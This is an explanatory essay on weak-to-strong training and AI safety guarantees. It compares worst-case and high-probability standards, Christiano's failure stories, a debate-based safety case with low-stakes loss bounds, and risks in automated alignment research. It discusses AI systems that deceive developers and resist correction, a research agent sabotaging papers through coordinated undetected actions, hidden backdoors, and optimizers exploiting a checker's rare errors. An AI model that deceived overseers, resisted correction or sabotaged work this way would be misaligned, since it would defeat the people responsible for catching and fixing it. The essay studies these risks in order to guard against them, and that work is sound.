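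If good and bad students pass the available tests equally often, the results give no information about the bias, so after 300 clean runs the credence in an unfavorable bias is still 10%, and the probability that the next student fails is still about 10%.

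## Is high probability an acceptable substitute for the worst case?

If repeated training can't show whether a student's bias is favorable, a developer needs another standard for deciding that the student is safe enough to use. Some researchers look for methods that would work with any bias a real model might plausibly have. Others accept a small failure rate and try to limit the damage.

### Which failure stories count

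Christiano wants to prevent what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. In *My research methodology* (2021), he looks for a training algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in such misalignment. The algorithm also has to be competitive enough that developers who use it don't fall far behind those who ignore the problem. He thinks this demanding standard could make research easier in some ways, since thinking of one way an algorithm might fail is often quicker than measuring how it behaves, and the result doesn't depend on guesses about what future AI will look like.

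The word "plausible" already makes this much weaker than a worst case over all learners, partly because a plausible story has to be consistent. Christiano considers an AI system that predicts its data by simulating the world at the level of atoms, and so never needs to represent the concepts people care about. This story turned out to be impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He then changed the story so that the system reasons with concepts that are merely simpler than human ones, or alien to them, which removed the contradiction but brought back the original difficulty.

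Christiano also ignores stories that depend on the model being too weak to understand roughly what people want. If every algorithm he can think of still fails, he may add an assumption about the world that makes success possible and discard the stories that violate it.

These restrictions exclude the patternless tasks behind the no-free-lunch theorem, because there is no plausible story in which the security of computer programs is such a task. A student that copies its supervisor is harder to exclude.

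In the discussion below the essay, Christiano says that he treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He also sees little difference between this standard and counting every logically and physically possible failure. He thinks researchers don't need to draw a sharp line if the best remaining failure story keeps getting less plausible as they improve the algorithm.

Christiano expects success to produce, at best, some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a failure story, rather than a proof of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the searchers were. He also thinks theory and experiments should proceed in parallel, because there may be no major theoretical insights to find.

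### Positions that tolerate some errors

Burns and colleagues start from experiments. They can test any pair of models on any task with known answers, without waiting for human labelers, and then make the setup more like the real problem. But they also write that aligning superhuman models in high-stakes settings will take an extremely high degree of trust, and that good benchmark results alone won't provide it. Researchers would also have to understand when and why a method works, including whether it holds up when another system optimizes against it. Much of their disagreement with Christiano is therefore about where to begin.

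A proposal from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, specifies how many errors are acceptable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI that learns by debating another AI in front of a judge. The safety case relies on an asymptotic guarantee, which is an argument that a system that performs well enough in training must be approximately aligned, meaning that it gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε of cases.

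Such a guarantee is useful only if a few errors can't cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues take their definition of a low-stakes setting from Christiano. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions between one round of retraining and the next, and T the total number of decisions. A setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training signal, the total loss relative to an aligned system is then at most on the order of

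ρk√T

Suppose each decision can cost at most $10 and developers retrain the system after every 100 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the limit on total losses after a million decisions is $1 million, or 10% of the $10 million at stake. After 100 million decisions, it is $10 million, or 1% of the $1 billion at stake. Retraining keeps correcting the system, so its average loss per decision falls.

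An imperfect training signal adds a second term, ρε′T, where ε′ is the error rate that remains after successful training. If ε′ is 1%, this term is also $10 million after 100 million decisions. It grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so it stays at 1% of the stakes however long training continues. If a single decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would be as large as the total stakes and the formula would provide no guarantee.

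Buhl and colleagues apply this to an AI agent that does research in an offline datacenter. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacenter. Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error is as harmful as the agent can make it. They then try to show that sabotaging a paper without detection would take more bad actions than the error rate allows.

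An average error rate isn't enough for that last step. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per period, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one period is below one in a million. But the average would also be 1% if a third of the periods contained 30 bad actions and the rest contained none. So the developer needs a limit on errors within each period, or evidence that they don't cluster. Buhl and colleagues recognize that errors might form a coordinated plan, and don't think current techniques can make their overall argument strong.

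Resolution, a nonprofit research organization that launched in June 2026, wants theoretical reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system, and argues that AI companies' experimental programs are unlikely to provide that confidence in advance. Asymptotic guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not aim to fill that gap. It hopes to prove guarantees that hold under stated assumptions about training, then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as possible. Its founders expect the theorems to be useful even where the assumptions don't strictly hold, but they describe their future theories and proofs as "toy" and say that further experiments could always add confidence.

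Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, are more concerned about errors that nobody notices. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of safety research and help estimate the risk from the next generation of AI. Some of this work has no clear criteria for success, and humans systematically misjudge it. The agents could therefore produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment without intending any harm. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here developers might release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

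These last three positions aren't independent. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote both papers and is a founder of Resolution, and two other researchers worked on both. The positions come from one group that combines theoretical guarantees with growing concern about whether people can check the assumptions.

### Reasons to accept a failure probability

Any method that learns from a random sample has some chance of failing, because the sample may be unrepresentative. A larger sample makes failure less likely but never impossible. A standard that allowed no chance of failure would rule out nearly all of learning theory.

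Learning theory offers only a narrow precedent for replacing the worst case with high probability. In the usual textbook definition of learnability, the probability covers only the draw of the training examples. The guarantee must still hold for the worst-case task, meaning any correct function in a stated class and any distribution of inputs.

Randomized algorithms often work the same way. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, uses random choices to check whether a number is prime. For any odd composite number, one round of the test has at most a 1/4 chance of failing to detect that it is composite. The rounds are independent, so 20 of them reduce the chance of a mistake to less than one in a trillion, whichever number is tested. A training recipe would offer comparable assurance if it worked for every bias in a realistic class and failed only with unlucky seeds. A recipe that works only when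 the bias is favorable is more like a primality test that always fails on certain numbers.

Another reason to relax the standard is that no adversary chooses the learner. Shlegeris draws the relevant distinction between searching for failures and encountering them by chance. A commenter on Christiano's essay similarly argues that most physically possible bridge designs would collapse, but you could reliably make money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand. Another commenter objects that this bet is safe because engineers know how to design bridges that stand, and that nobody yet has a comparable design for advanced AI.

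The comparison with chance is also limited in weak-to-strong training, because gradient descent selects for functions that match the labels, and a copy of the supervisor matches them best. Without an adversary, a developer can consider how likely each bias is, but still needs a way to estimate those probabilities.

A worst-case standard that no method can meet also doesn't help a developer choose between methods. Plain fine-tuning and the confidence loss both fail a standard that requires success with every conceivable learner, even though the confidence loss recovered much more of the performance gap on language tasks.

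Christiano's version gives more guidance because different methods fail in different stories. Early stopping fails if the student learns the supervisor's errors before it learns the task. The confidence loss fails if the student's own early answers are less reliable than the labels they override. If one method fails in only some of the stories where another fails, it is better by this standard. But these two methods fail in different stories, so choosing between them requires judging which story is more probable. Christiano counts finding a simple case where every method fails as a second kind of success.

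### Reasons to reject it

A failure probability over seeds can understate the total risk, because every run may share the same unfavorable bias. In the earlier calculation with a 10% chance of such a bias, it accounted for nearly all of the risk.

The developer can respond by varying what the runs share. Success across several architectures and pretraining datasets would be better evidence than hundreds of runs from one pretrained model. But the students may still not be independent, since Goel and colleagues found that capable models from different developers tend to make similar mistakes. The next, more capable model also might not have the same favorable bias.

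Irving doubts that good behavior learned in one setting will carry over to another. In a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he describes Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind that had learned to answer factual questions while avoiding racist statements. After the team also trained it on poetry, it still avoided racism in factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. He expects a larger change when models move from human-level to superhuman ability, since all the existing data come from before that point.

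The interviewer suggests that more capable models would not make Sparrow's mistake. Irving accepts that generalization may improve with capability but thinks developers rely on it too much. He also says that AI companies trust experiments because these have worked well for them for years, and that the companies may be right. His example shows that good behavior can fail to carry over to a new kind of task, but a single older model is too little evidence to tell how often this happens.

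Even if the average error rate is low, errors may fall on the inputs where they do the most harm. A post by UK AISI discusses this problem for human judges who are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which ones. That bound may hold for the questions people normally receive, but a trained AI system can change which questions come up, and most of the new ones could be among the small fraction that people get wrong.

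The same thing can happen to a student that checks code. Suppose it misjudges only one insecure program in every 1,000, but gives that program a higher security score than any other. A coding system writes several candidate programs and submits the one with the highest score.

| Candidates per submission | Chance that the submitted program is a misjudged one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
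| 1,000 | 63% |

The student is equally accurate on randomly chosen programs in every row, and nobody in this example is trying to deceive it. Choosing the program with the highest score is still enough to find its mistakes. This is why Burns and colleagues want to know whether a weakly supervised reward model remains reliable when another model trains to maximize its scores.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that the errors left after training might be mostly harmless, because people may be less likely to miss severe problems than minor ones. This is plausible for problems that are easy to see once they become severe, but less so for a deliberately hidden backdoor, because its severity gives someone a reason to make it hard to find.

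Testing creates a related difficulty. If a developer retrains whenever a student fails the tests, every student that the developer finally uses has passed them. Any failures that remain must be ones the tests missed. Here are two invented training recipes with equally many undetectable failures:

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Good students | 50% | 1% |
| Bad students that fail the tests | 45% | 94% |
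| Bad students that pass the tests | 5% | 5% |
| Average number of runs until one passes | 1.8 | 16.7 |
| Share of passing students that are bad | 9% | 83% |

Retraining helps in both cases. With Recipe A, it reduces the chance of using a bad student from 50% to 9%. But more retraining can't lower it further, and with Recipe B a student that passes the tests is still probably bad. The number of attempts is therefore worth recording. A developer who needed 17 runs should be less confident than one who needed two, unless there is separate evidence that the tests miss very few failures.

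The problem is worse if the developer changes the training method after each failure, since the changes can gradually adapt the student to the tests. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about AI-written research. When training rewards human approval, the remaining mistakes are increasingly those that reviewers don't notice. Irving gives an example from the board game Go, in which a program trained only to beat one weak opponent learns tricks that work on that opponent but loses badly to a strong one.

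A developer can reduce this effect by reserving some tests and using them only once. This reveals whether a student has adapted to the earlier tests, but it doesn't help with tasks that nobody can judge.

### Three standards between the extremes

Taken together, these arguments support accepting a failure probability over seeds, data order and sampling. They don't support treating the student's bias as one more random draw, because repeating the training doesn't average it out. A developer can deal with the bias by restricting it to a stated class, by testing an assumption about it, or by limiting what its errors can cost. For a student that checks programs for security, the resulting claims might look like this:

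| Standard | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Worst case over a stated class of biases | Every student that labels at least 95% of programs the same way after harmless rewriting, and fits the weak labels well enough, errs on at most 5% of programs. |
| High probability conditional on a tested assumption | If students learn to recognize insecure code before they learn the supervisor's mistakes, at most 1 run in 100 produces a student that errs on more than 5% of programs. |
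| Average error with bounded stakes | The student errs on at most 5% of the programs it reviews in use, and no error can cost more than $1,000 before someone corrects it. |

A worst-case guarantee over a class of students needs a class broad enough to include the real student and narrow enough to exclude a copy of the supervisor. The expansion theorem is a guarantee of this kind, and its class is defined by robustness and agreement with the weak labels. The developer can check both properties on the finished student, but can't check the theorem's assumption about the data.

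The class could also be defined by how strongly its learners disfavor copying. In the earlier Bayesian example with a supervisor that errs on 10% of inputs, the copy gains about 470 bits over 1,000 labels. Training on 1,000 labels therefore works, on average, for every learner that starts with a penalty of more than 470 bits on the copy. The developer would only need to know that the penalty exceeds this minimum. Nobody can currently measure such a penalty in a large neural network, so a practical version would need a property that researchers can observe.

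A high-probability claim does not identify which inputs the student gets wrong, so security would require a separate limit for backdoored programs.

**High probability conditional on a tested assumption** is close to what Resolution proposes. Let β be the probability that the assumption is false, given the test results, and δ the failure probability of a run if it is true. The total probability of failure is at most

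β + δ

Anyone making a weak-to-strong claim would therefore have to report both δ and β, since β may be the larger part of the risk. A theorem can supply δ, but estimating β requires evidence about the actual student.

Tests reduce β only if they would probably fail when the assumption is false. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% credence that it is false. A true assumption always passes the test, and a false one passes 20% of the time. After one success, β falls to about 2.2%. After ten successes it depends on how the tests are related:

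| Relation between the ten tests | Probability that the assumption is false |
|---|---|
| Independent of one another | About 1 in 90 million |
| All pass or fail together | 2.2% |

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that all support the safety of a new AI system but share an assumption that nobody has identified. They warn that counting the papers as ten independent pieces of evidence would make the system look far safer than it is. In weak-to-strong research, tests on different datasets may share the assumption that a student behaves the same way on tasks that experts can't judge. A student that behaves differently on those tasks can still pass every test.

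This standard therefore depends on understanding how training selects among functions. Ansh, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2023 that assuming little progress on inductive biases conflicts with the whole weak-to-strong research direction.

**Average error with bounded stakes** requires the least theory but depends most on the setting in which developers use the student. PGR doesn't help here, because the expected cost depends on the absolute error rate. The developer has to measure that rate on the inputs the student receives, including any that other systems selected using the student's scores. If the student reviews 10,000 programs a month, errs on 5% of them, and each error costs at most $1,000, the errors cost at most $500,000 a month.

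That calculation needs a reliable error rate, which is hard to obtain when the only labels come from the weak supervisor. A commenter on the UK AISI post asked how experiments could establish such a rate for questions without known answers. A reply suggests giving some of the questions to larger teams with more time and expertise, which gives at least partial evidence. It also suggests designing the system to tolerate as many human errors as possible while remaining useful. This second approach makes the tolerance as high as is practical, but doesn't establish that it is high enough for safety.

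Retraining also depends on good labels. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by human judges to average out over training but treat systematic ones as a separate problem. If the weak supervisor calls every backdoored program secure, retraining the student each week on the supervisor's new labels repeats the mistake. The low-stakes argument works for weak-to-strong training only if some later corrections come from a better source, such as an expert review or the discovery of an actual break-in, and the developer can survive the errors that happen before those corrections. A limit of $1,000 per error is realistic for a program in an isolated test environment, but not for one that controls a hospital's power supply.
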